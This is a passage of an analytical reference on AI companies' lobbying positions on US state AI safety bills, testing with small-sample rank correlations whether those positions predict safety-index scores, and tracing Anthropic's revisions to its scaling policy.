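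*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) offers a broader defence, citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. Over half put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster from AI at 10 percent or more. Alexander also notes that the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies to protect. This is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear of AI disaster. But it doesn't explain why a company backs a particular bill, because a law can have sincere supporters and still benefit others commercially, as when bootleggers profited from the law that Yandle's Baptists supported.

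### Writing existing practice into law

Anthropic's letter on SB 53 described the bill as formalising existing practices, and the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, described it similarly. The office's September 2025 press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, said that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntary commitments to test their models and adopt safety protocols, and that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field".

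In such a case, the company's position results from its existing practices, so companies that endorse the law will tend to have better practices even though endorsing it did not change those practices.

A company may still gain commercially from a law that only requires what it already does. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want such laws so that they can avoid further compliance spending while forcing competitors "to be operating at that level".

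If this is the motive, a company would endorse the duties it already meets, ask legislators to remove the others, and change nothing when the law takes effect. But existing commitments can't fully explain who supported SB 53, because all four companies had made them and only Anthropic registered its support. The other three may not have been fully keeping their commitments, may have wanted the freedom to drop them, or may have objected to regulation by individual states.

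A safety law can also benefit a careful company because, as Anthropic argued for SB 53, competition might otherwise push the company to cut back on safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyses a related problem with a mathematical model in which a regulator sets minimum safety standards, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and specialist firms adapt it for particular uses. Suitable standards for both the developer and the specialists act as a commitment device, and the resulting product is safer and performs better than with no rules or with rules for only one of them. The firms studied are suppliers and customers, so the analysis doesn't prove that rival developers would benefit in the same way, but it shows how companies can gain from a rule that restricts them.

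In the same model, weak rules that apply only to the specialists can make the technology less safe than no rules at all. This is a reason to be wary of companies that want lawmakers to regulate only the uses of AI. Three of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study said companies had pushed for regulating uses instead of general-purpose models.

Companies may also develop safety practices partly to influence the law. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that when a company publishes a framework and tests its models, it makes self-regulation look sufficient, which weakens the case for binding rules. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that a wildfire runs out of fuel.

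Yew and Judge find that companies treat these tests in their frameworks as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs more safeguards, but stress how young the science is when legislators propose binding rules. OpenAI called risk evaluation "nascent" in 2023. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote about SB 1047 that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

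The two claims are compatible, because a test can be good enough to guide a company's decisions without being settled enough to write into a statute. Yew and Judge don't argue that the tests fail to protect anyone. Their evidence is mostly companies' own statements, compared with the laws those statements discussed, and it can't establish motive. But their argument does complicate the comparison between positions and practice. If a company wrote its framework partly to influence legislators, the framework will match its lobbying whether or not the company is careful, so the tests the company ran are better evidence of its practices.

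### Accepting a mild law to avoid a worse one

A company that would prefer no regulation may still back a bill if it expects something worse otherwise. Suppose a mild law would cost the company $5 million a year. Without it, there is a 30 percent chance of a stricter law costing $50 million a year, an expected cost of $15 million a year. If the mild law removes that risk, supporting it saves the company $10 million a year on average.

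OpenAI's lobbying is the clearest example of a company trying to limit how many different laws it faces. In March 2025 it asked the federal government to override state AI laws, while state legislatures had more than 781 AI bills pending, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). That August, in a letter to Governor Newsom, it proposed that California treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, as PYMNTS reported.

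By May 2026 federal legislation had stalled, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was promoting what he calls "reverse federalism". Under this plan, large states would pass matching laws that serve as a national standard until Congress adopts one. Politico described the aim as state laws "that the industry can live with".

The companies have a serious case against conflicting state rules. A developer generally offers the same model throughout the country, so it can't easily build one version for Illinois and another for California. If states define incidents differently and set different deadlines, the people trying to contain an incident also have to work out which reports to file and where. If each state requires its own audit, the developer pays several times for much the same information. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026)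 argues that a patchwork would be hard for regulators to enforce and would divert developers' resources from safety, especially at small companies. He also thinks states are the wrong bodies to judge national security risks, because federal experts have classified information and technical resources that states lack. In his view, a single American standard would provide a basis for an international one.

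Another objection to state laws is that one or two large states can end up setting policy for people who cannot vote there, because companies often find it simplest to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Thierer made this argument about California and New York in his congressional testimony, *AI at a Crossroads*, and counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills across the country.

That count greatly overstates how many laws might conflict on frontier safety. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) finds that only a handful of bills each session deal with catastrophic risks from advanced models, and that the three state laws that do so have nearly identical definitions and requirements. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise concluded that the "much-feared chaos of conflicting state regulations" had not materialised. Lehane could reply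 that the laws match partly because companies lobbied for that. Even so, a developer can meet all three reporting deadlines, with some inconvenience, by always using the shortest.

One test of whether a company objects to conflicting rules or to strict ones is whether it would accept a single federal law as strict as the strictest state's. OpenAI's record is mixed. Its federal blueprint of June 2026 would write the three state laws into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. It would also go beyond any of the state laws by requiring the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models before release. But the centre couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation wasn't finished by a deadline. The institute warns that preemption could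 take effect before the evaluation methods and auditors exist, leaving a period with neither working state laws nor a working federal system.

A company that wants one national standard may still want a strict one. Anthropic also prefers a federal framework to separate state rules, and it proposed, eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail testing.

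The Illinois negotiations also show why an endorsement should be compared with the other bills available. Anthropic had supported a stricter House bill that added protections for children using chatbots. Moore (2026) reports in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* that Senator Mary Edly-Allen had sponsored a Senate version of that bill but then backed SB 315, citing "recommendations and red lines" from the negotiations. Moore doesn't report whose red lines they were. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, so someone who looked only at the final bill would miss that Anthropic had been willing to accept a stricter one.

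But OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill that requires yearly outside audits, which campaigners had failed to get into either of the earlier laws. A company that wanted only the mildest available law would have asked Illinois to copy California's.

Before these laws existed, policy experts worried more about weak regulation than about companies using regulation to keep out competitors. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with experts from government, research and civil society, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, while the use of AI policy to affect competition came up in only three interviews. One expert thought companies weren't yet seeking to block competitors because they hadn't commercialised their products successfully, which they have since done. Another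 thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

In the 17 interviews, experts most often described companies influencing policy by setting the agenda (15 interviews), advocating directly (13) and influencing academics (10). Most didn't think industry had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues also noted that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. The study is small and records what experts believed in early 2024, so it can't establish why OpenAI backed a particular bill in 2026.

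### Trading transparency for protection from lawsuits

A company may agree to publish more about its safety work if the law protects it from being sued in return. Illinois's SB 3444, a different bill from SB 315, offered this trade. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, the text of SB 3444, a developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" caused by its model if it had met three conditions:

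- it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- it had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model;
- it had published a transparency report when it released the model.

A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model had to have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The shield covered only critical harms, so victims could still have sued over an accident that injured 50 people but not over one that injured 100.

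A developer with a similar protocol could also have qualified by agreeing to the EU Code's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to test its models. OpenAI had proposed a very similar shortcut to Newsom, but without the immunity. It had already signed the EU Code and published a framework, so it would probably have gained immunity without doing anything new.

OpenAI backed the bill, saying the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). One could also argue that a developer can take every reasonable precaution and still face ruinous claims because a criminal misused its model. Protection that depends on following a published protocol gives the developer a reason to write one and keep to it.

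That defence works only if the protocol has to be good. The bill required a "high-level summary" of the company's tests, thresholds and safeguards, and let the company choose the thresholds and redact trade secrets. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Fortune that this was a very weak requirement in exchange for "near total protection from liability". Anat Lior of Drexel University pointed out that companies that do highly dangerous things are typically liable whether or not they were at fault, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case.

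Anthropic opposed SB 3444 as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", although the bill would probably have protected Anthropic too, because it had signed the EU Code and published a framework. It supported another bill, SB 3261, which would have required a public plan for safety and child protection and made developers liable if their models seriously harmed a child.

Support for a liability shield should count slightly against a company, because a careless developer has more to gain from one. If a careful developer has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage for which it would have to pay, the shield is worth about $1 million a year to it. For a careless developer with a 1 percent chance, it is worth about $10 million a year. But OpenAI's support for SB 3444 and Anthropic's opposition are both weak evidence, because experts told Munis that the bill was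 unlikely to pass. OpenAI therefore had little to gain by supporting it, and Anthropic gave up little by opposing it while winning an argument with a rival.

The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* record. By then OpenAI had endorsed SB 315, which enforces its duties with fines, and in June OpenAI called for liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, in its federal blueprint. OpenAI's support for safety laws therefore didn't depend on getting immunity in return. But the blueprint gives only a general principle on liability, so it doesn't show how much liability OpenAI would accept in a real bill.

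### Why a careful company may also be self-interested

A company that has already paid for good safeguards can have a commercial reason to support a law requiring them, because it gains an advantage when a careless rival of the same size has to pay for them too. In that case, its endorsement is self-interested but is also evidence of good safety practice.

A large company can have a commercial reason to back a safety law even if it isn't careful about safety. A $20 million compliance bill might be trivial for it but ruinous for a start-up. To interpret a self-interested endorsement, an outsider therefore has to know whether the company's advantage comes from its safeguards or its size. It helps to compare companies of similar size and to ask what each would have to change to comply.

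Sincere concern doesn't guarantee good practice either. Executives who fear a catastrophe may still cut testing short if they believe a less careful rival will otherwise get ahead.

A company's motives for backing a safety law need to be tested separately from its safety practices. One sign of motive is whether the company still supports a bill after lawmakers remove the provision that would benefit it, but evidence of practice has to come from what the company does about risk. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 suggests that it wanted less exposure to lawsuits, yet on risk assessment, the Future of Life Institute's index ranks OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, which had opposed the bill.

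## Comparing positions with safety scores across companies

If companies that support safety laws also have better safety practices, the five American developers should rank in a similar order on policy position and safety score. The correlations in this section illustrate that test. They are this reference's own calculations, not the findings of a published study.

This section compares positions on SB 315, the Illinois law that requires yearly outside audits, with safety scores from the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index. The companies and their associations took these positions in spring 2026, and the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the two measures are close in time.

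| Company | Safety score | Position on SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Supported |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Supported |
| Google | 2.01 | Opposed through a trade association |
| Meta | 1.32 | Opposed through a trade association |
| xAI | 0.65 | Silent |

Kendall's tau-b is a rank correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two orderings agree. It compares companies two at a time, so five companies make ten pairs. The orderings agree on a pair if the company with the higher safety score also has the more favourable position, with support ranked above silence and silence above opposition.

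Six pairs agree, because Anthropic and OpenAI each rank above Google, Meta and xAI on both measures. Two disagree: Google and Meta have higher scores than xAI, but their association opposed the bill and xAI said nothing. The other two pairs tie, since Anthropic and OpenAI took the same position, as did Google and Meta. The formula allows for ties:

tau-b = (agreeing − disagreeing) ÷ √((pairs − pairs tied on score) × (pairs − pairs tied on position))

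Here that is (6 − 2) ÷ √(10 × 8), or 0.45.

With only five companies, a correlation of 0.45 could easily arise by chance. There are 30 ways to distribute two supports, two oppositions and one silence among five companies, and seven of them give a correlation of 0.45 or more. If positions were unrelated to safety scores, a correlation at least this high would turn up almost a quarter of the time.

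The index's Information Sharing score is partly based on companies' policy positions. Leaving out that domain doesn't change the order of the five companies, so the result is still 0.45.

### Other reasonable choices

The result depends heavily on the choice of law and scores, and on how disputed positions are coded. The table's last column shows how many of the possible arrangements of positions would match the scores at least as well as the actual one.

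| Law and coding | Safety scores | Tau-b | As good or better by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 315, as above | Summer 2026 | 0.45 | 7 of 30 |
| SB 315, Google and Meta silent | Summer 2026 | 0.77 | 1 of 10 |
| SB 315, as above | Summer 2026, Risk Assessment only | 0.27 | 9 of 30 |
| SB 53, OpenAI opposed | December 2025 | 0.36 | 6 of 20 |
| SB 53, OpenAI silent | December 2025 | 0.67 | 3 of 30 |
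| SB 1047, xAI in favour | Summer 2026 | -0.12 | 14 of 20 |
| SB 1047, xAI in favour | December 2024 | 0.12 | 10 of 20 |

Neither Google nor Meta opposed SB 315 in its own name, so a strict coder would call both silent. They then tie with xAI, both disagreements disappear, and the correlation rises to 0.77. Sorting companies only by whether they endorsed the bill gives the same correlation. This coding is probably fairer, because it is hard to see why xAI should rank above Google for having said nothing. But 0.77 is the highest value possible with so many ties, and a random arrangement would reach it one time in ten.

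The Risk Assessment domain covers testing and leaves out policy engagement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have a C+ there, so the two companies that endorsed SB 315 no longer rank above Google, and the correlation falls to 0.27. This result is fragile too. Google tied with Anthropic and OpenAI only because reviewers lowered their grades from the B both had in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), where Google already had a C+. Using those earlier grades with the same positions on SB 315 would give a correlation of 0.63.

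OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, Anthropic mildly supported it, and Elon Musk posted in favour of it. If Musk's post counts as xAI's position, the company with the lowest safety score has the most favourable position, and the correlation between positions and safety scores is slightly negative. If xAI counts as silent, the correlation is slightly positive, at 0.12.

Positions from 2024 are more fairly compared with scores from 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) gave Anthropic 2.13, Google DeepMind 1.55, OpenAI 1.32, xAI 0.75 and Meta 0.65. With these scores, xAI ranks above Meta, so one more pair agrees and the result changes from -0.12 to 0.12.

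That improvement comes from a flaw in the measure. In 2024, xAI beat Meta in only one of the six domains, Transparency & Communication, where xAI got a C and Meta got an F. That domain counted lobbying on safety regulations and penalised companies that did not take part in the institute's survey. Without that domain, Meta moves ahead of xAI and the correlation returns to -0.12.

The same thing happens with SB 53. In December 2025, xAI was just ahead of Meta overall, but averaging the letter grades for the other five domains puts Meta ahead, at 0.92 to 0.66. One of the two correlations for SB 53 then falls from 0.36 to 0.12, and the other from 0.67 to 0.45. Some of the apparent agreement between positions and practice is therefore due to the index grading both.

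### Last year's scores predict better

Any predictor should be compared with the simple assumption that the companies will stay in the same order as in the previous index. Between the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 and summer 2026 editions, only Meta and xAI changed places, so nine of the ten pairs of companies kept their order and the correlation is 0.8. Only 5 of the 120 possible orderings would match at least as well. If Information Sharing is left out of both editions, the order is the same in each.

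Older editions work fairly well too. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 scores rank the companies in the same order as its December 2025 scores, so they also give 0.8, a year ahead. The December 2024 scores give 0.6.

This comparison favours the old scores because the same institute produced both editions, using mostly the same indicators and many of the same reviewers. Some of the stability in the scores may therefore reflect the reviewers' settled opinions of each company.

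FAR.AI's July 2026 test of safeguards avoids that problem. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those on Google's and xAI's did not. Support for SB 315 divides the four companies the same way, but so does the December 2025 index, where Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest scores. The endorsements therefore would not have helped someone who already knew those scores predict the test results.

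Positions also would not have corrected the index's one mistake, which was scoring xAI above Meta in December. The two companies' positions on SB 315 suggest the same wrong order, since Meta's association opposed the bill and xAI stayed silent. This small amount of evidence does not support the strongest version of the claim, that positions add to what an outsider already knows about a company's practices.

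Changes in companies' positions don't match changes in their safety scores well either. OpenAI went from opposing SB 1047 to endorsing SB 315, but its score barely changed between the last two editions, from 2.31 to 2.28. Meta's score rose from 1.10 to 1.32 while its association was fighting the Illinois bill. However, the institute finished collecting evidence soon after OpenAI's endorsement, so the latest score would not reflect any improvement that followed.

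### Why five companies are too few

Researchers usually want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real relationship, while accepting a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. For an ordinary correlation r, the number of companies this takes is roughly

n = 3 + (2.8 ÷ z)², where z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

The 2.8 combines the two error rates. If r is 0.5, z is 0.549 and n is about 29 companies. Kendall's tau is usually lower than the ordinary correlation for the same data, so a true tau of 0.45 indicates a stronger relationship than an ordinary correlation of 0.45. Detecting it would take roughly 20 companies, still four times as many as there are. With five companies, even a perfect match on SB 315 would occur by chance in one of 30 arrangements.

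Adding the other four companies in the index, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, would enlarge the sample, but none has a recorded position on SB 315. Coding all four as silent reduces the correlation from 0.45 to 0.14, because their low scores create eight more pairs in which a silent company scores below Google or Meta. This change shows only that companies based in Hangzhou, Beijing and Paris did not lobby in Illinois.

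One could instead use each company's position on its own country's laws, but those positions are hard to compare. The Future of Life Institute records that DeepSeek helped draft a voluntary Chinese standard on the security of generative AI, which does not mention frontier risks. Alibaba helped draft a binding standard on labelling AI-generated content. Helping to write a government standard is different from endorsing a bill that a legislature might reject. Silence is also hard to compare, because DeepSeek's may not be its own choice. The institute cites a Reuters report that Beijing had told the company not to speak to the media without approval.

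The scores are also hard to compare across countries. The institute notes that voluntary commitments are common in the United States, while Chinese companies may respond more to draft laws and official standards. In its July 2025 edition, the institute acknowledged that it was grading Chinese companies on self-governance and information sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. A low score may therefore partly reflect how little a company follows American disclosure habits.

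Mistral would be easier to include because it has a law to take a position on, the EU's AI Act. The institute records that Mistral's chief executive considers the Act far from ideal but in a "workable state". That view is neither support nor opposition, and including Mistral would add only one company.

### The White House commitments

The closest existing study covers more companies but addresses a slightly different question. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) examined whether 16 companies had done what they promised the Biden administration. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

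The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each using wording from the commitments. A company got one point for an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. The researchers used evidence published up to the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent. The whole team then settled the rest.

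Scores averaged 53 percent and ranged from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. The companies had all made essentially the same promises, so an outsider could have inferred very little about a company's score from the fact that it had signed.

xAI did not sign. The table shows the other four developers' results on the commitments closest to the safety practices considered here, with the overall score across all 30 indicators.

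| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models by trying to make them misbehave | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Sharing information about risks | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Protecting model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Public reporting | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| Overall | 83% | 80% | 77% | 67% |

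OpenAI leads Anthropic overall by one indicator because of commitments outside this table, such as supporting research on society's greatest challenges, on which Anthropic scored zero.

The two companies that endorsed SB 315 in 2026 had the highest scores at the end of 2024. This fits the explanation that companies endorse laws requiring what they already do. But with only four companies, there is a one in six probability that this match would occur by chance. The pattern is also weaker for SB 1047, the bill California debated in 2024. OpenAI had the highest score even though it had opposed that bill only months earlier.

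Protection of model weights was the weakest area, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero according to the paper's text. The average score is 17 percent in the abstract but 23 percent in the results section, apparently because Palantir gets zero in the text and full marks in the tables. Both averages are low, but Wang and colleagues scored what companies disclosed, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. Some signatories also had few weights to protect because they largely don't develop models.

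Companies could also get credit too easily. The average score for watermarking and related ways of tracing AI-generated content was 92 percent, partly because companies that make no audio or image models met the requirement automatically. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child exploitation.

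The study can't show whether signing changed what any company did. That would require knowing what the signatories were doing before July 2023, or what similar companies that didn't sign did afterwards. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish reports explaining what they did differently because of their commitments.

### Size, age and business model

In that study, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in the second.

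These two findings are mostly the same, because six of the seven companies in the first round are the six forum members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, below the second-round average, so signing early went with a high score only among forum members.

Joining the forum may not have made those companies safer either. Its members are mostly large companies with well-known frontier models, and the White House wrote the commitments with such models in mind. Large companies can afford safety researchers, lawyers and staff to document their work. The same resources help them lobby, join associations and sign declarations, so size could produce a correlation between positions and scores even if neither affects the other.

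Company size can't fully explain how the five developers rank. Google and Meta are much larger than Anthropic and OpenAI but score lower. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute considered adding a third of a point to the scores of companies with far fewer staff or much weaker models, and found that this wouldn't have changed the ranking.

Age may matter more for xAI, which Musk founded in 2023. It has had less time to build a safety team or a policy department, which could explain both its low score and its silence on most bills. This explanation will become less convincing as xAI ages, particularly since its score has fallen.

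The business model is the hardest of the three to separate from policy positions. Anthropic and OpenAI make most of their money from selling AI, while Google and Meta make most of theirs from advertising and have long belonged to associations that lobby on many other subjects. Coding a company as opposed to a bill because its association opposed it therefore partly measures whether the company is an older, diversified technology firm. On SB 315, the two specialist companies that took a position supported the bill, and the two diversified ones were on the opposing side. The data can't show whether Anthropic and OpenAI score higher for the same reasons they back safety laws or because AI is their main business.

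If xAI is grouped with Anthropic and OpenAI, only two informative pairs of companies have similar business models. In both pairs, policy positions and safety scores rank the companies in the same order. All the other pairs either compare a specialist with a diversified company or have tied positions.

Releasing model weights is another possible common cause. In 2024 the institute's reviewers marked Meta down for publishing its weights, because users could then remove the safeguards. A company that releases its weights also has more reason to fear laws that hold developers responsible for how others use their models. Meta's low score and its opposition to SB 1047 could both follow from its decision to release weights.

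### Executives' warnings are a poor guide

The Future of Life Institute based its "unreliable proxy" finding on three companies, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, whose leaders' public messages did not match what the companies did.

The gap at Google is partly between two sets of leaders. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that the world must take AI risks as seriously as climate change. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the 2025 AI summit in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out. The reviewers found the company largely uncooperative on policy. Anyone who took Hassabis's warnings as Google's position would have expected different lobbying.

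OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged senators in 2023 to introduce licences and outside audits, but in 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Musk told jurors in his 2026 court case against Altman that AI "could kill us all", but the institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at his company, xAI.

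These warnings also predict safety scores poorly in the pair-counting test. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all warned of catastrophic risks, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has shown less urgency about them. Ranking those four companies above Meta gives a correlation of 0.32 with the Summer 2026 scores, and two of the five possible choices for last place would give a correlation at least that high. The match is poor mainly because the four include both the highest-scoring company and the lowest.

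The institute's finding gives outsiders a reason to rely on a company's position on a specific bill rather than its chief executive's warnings. The finding applies less clearly to Anthropic, which the institute did not include in it and whose policy engagement the reviewers described as generally positive.

### Four companies weakened their pause pledges

One important change in safety practice had no visible relation to the companies' policy positions. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped a pledge to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, all five American developers had promised to set out conditions for pausing.

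| Company | Position on SB 315 | Change the reviewers described |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supported | Replaced its commitment to pause with a promise to consider it, depending on competitors |
| OpenAI | Supported | Left room to adjust its requirements according to what competitors do |
| Google DeepMind | Opposed through a trade association | Effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework |
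| Meta | Opposed through a trade association | Went back on its pause commitments |

The changes may not be equally large, and the institute did not grade them separately. A finer measure might show that the two endorsers kept more of their promises than the other two companies did. But anyone who expected companies that supported safety laws to keep a pledge to pause would have been wrong about both Anthropic and OpenAI.

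xAI is missing from the institute's list, which is not much to its credit. The reviewers said that xAI's framework had no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing models, so there was little for it to weaken.

Competition is the most likely common cause. Whether or not it supports safety laws, a company that pauses alone loses time, customers and perhaps investors while its rivals continue. One reviewer complained that every developer now allows itself to be less strict when competitors don't apply similar practices. No company has to pause first if each makes its restraint depend on the others.

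The retreat is also compatible with sincere support for regulation, since a company that would lose too much by pausing alone may want a law that binds its competitors too. But none of the three state laws requires anyone to pause, so supporting them did not commit Anthropic or OpenAI to replacing the promises they had weakened. Axios wrote that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable alternative.

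## What Anthropic and xAI did after backing safety bills

In August 2024, Anthropic and Elon Musk each gave California's SB 1047 cautious support. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first of nine companies for safety practices and Musk's company, xAI, seventh. An outsider who took the two statements as equally good evidence of care would have badly misjudged one of the companies. Following each company in date order helps explain the difference because it shows what they did once supporting safety meant giving up more.

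### Anthropic up to the end of 2025

Anthropic's backing for SB 1047 was conditional and then cautious, but it endorsed SB 53 outright in September 2025, before the final vote. It would have preferred federal rules, but wrote that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington", according to FeedBagel's *Anthropic Endorses California's SB 53 AI Regulation Bill*.

This preference explains how Anthropic could ask for a federal standard in 2025 while opposing federal preemption. No federal safety law existed, so overriding state laws would have left nothing in their place. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* describes the same combination of support for state transparency bills and calls for a national standard.

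Anthropic's practices at the time broadly matched its position. It was the first company to publish a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reports that Anthropic pointed to its scaling policy and system cards as examples when it endorsed the bill. Anthropic rewrote the scaling policy five months after the endorsement.

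### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic wrote in its original policy that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind, according to PC Gamer. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

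Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to maintain whatever its competitors do from a more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table draws on both versions and on the comparison by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

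| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a model without adequate safeguards | Anthropic promised not to | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Protecting model weights from state-backed thieves | A commitment for more capable future models | A recommendation for the industry |
| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic had to argue in writing that it had made the risks acceptable | No longer a threshold |
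| Regular public reports on overall risk | Not required | Required every three to six months, with some redactions |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | In force | Still in force |

Anthropic justified the change mainly by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. It also said that politics had turned against regulation and that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone. For example, it cited a report by the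 research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger a pause. Without that incentive, Anthropic might assess risks more honestly. But a pause by a leading company would have been a credible warning because it was expensive, and it might have pushed governments to act. A published report in which the company admits to a high risk and then justifies releasing the model anyway is unlikely to have that effect.

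Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. "Highly capable" here means, roughly, that the model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
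- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise binds Anthropic in a close race with at least one careless competitor. The first doesn't apply when the race is close, and a single careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second. A promise to pause would matter most in such a race.

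The old promise was weaker than many people believed. From version 2.0 onwards, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, in which case Anthropic said it would press the US government to act. The main change is that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors were lax, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Under the old arrangement, it would have had to invoke an exception to go ahead, and outsiders could have cited a clear promise against it.

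Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, were at first rather negative about the change but came to think that admitting the limits was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep. They were less reassured about policy. They argued that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should press harder for strong regulation, and that its efforts seemed to fall short of what its own reasoning implied.

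SB 53 did not hold Anthropic to the promise. Anthropic meets its duties under the law through a separate compliance framework, so it could rewrite its scaling policy without necessarily changing its legal obligations. In its letter on SB 53, Anthropic had warned that competition could push developers to cut back on safety, and within months it cited competition as its reason for doing so.

Later revisions made smaller changes. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but any company can do that, so the clarification added no commitment. Version 3.2, later that month, was more useful because it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

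### Illinois and the 2026 index

Anthropic later endorsed Illinois's audit bill, SB 315, and helped change it. According to WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, legislators amended the bill after requests and recommendations from Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency, the group Secure AI and Senate Republicans. The amendments moved a deadline from 2027 to 2028 and clarified that the bill created no civil liability, but they also added requirements to the transparency framework and made large developers file disclosure statements and pay fees.

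WTTW doesn't report who asked for which amendment, so the amendments are weak evidence that Anthropic tried to soften the bill. The liability clause doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444, because declining to create a new right to sue is different from protecting developers from lawsuits that people can already bring.

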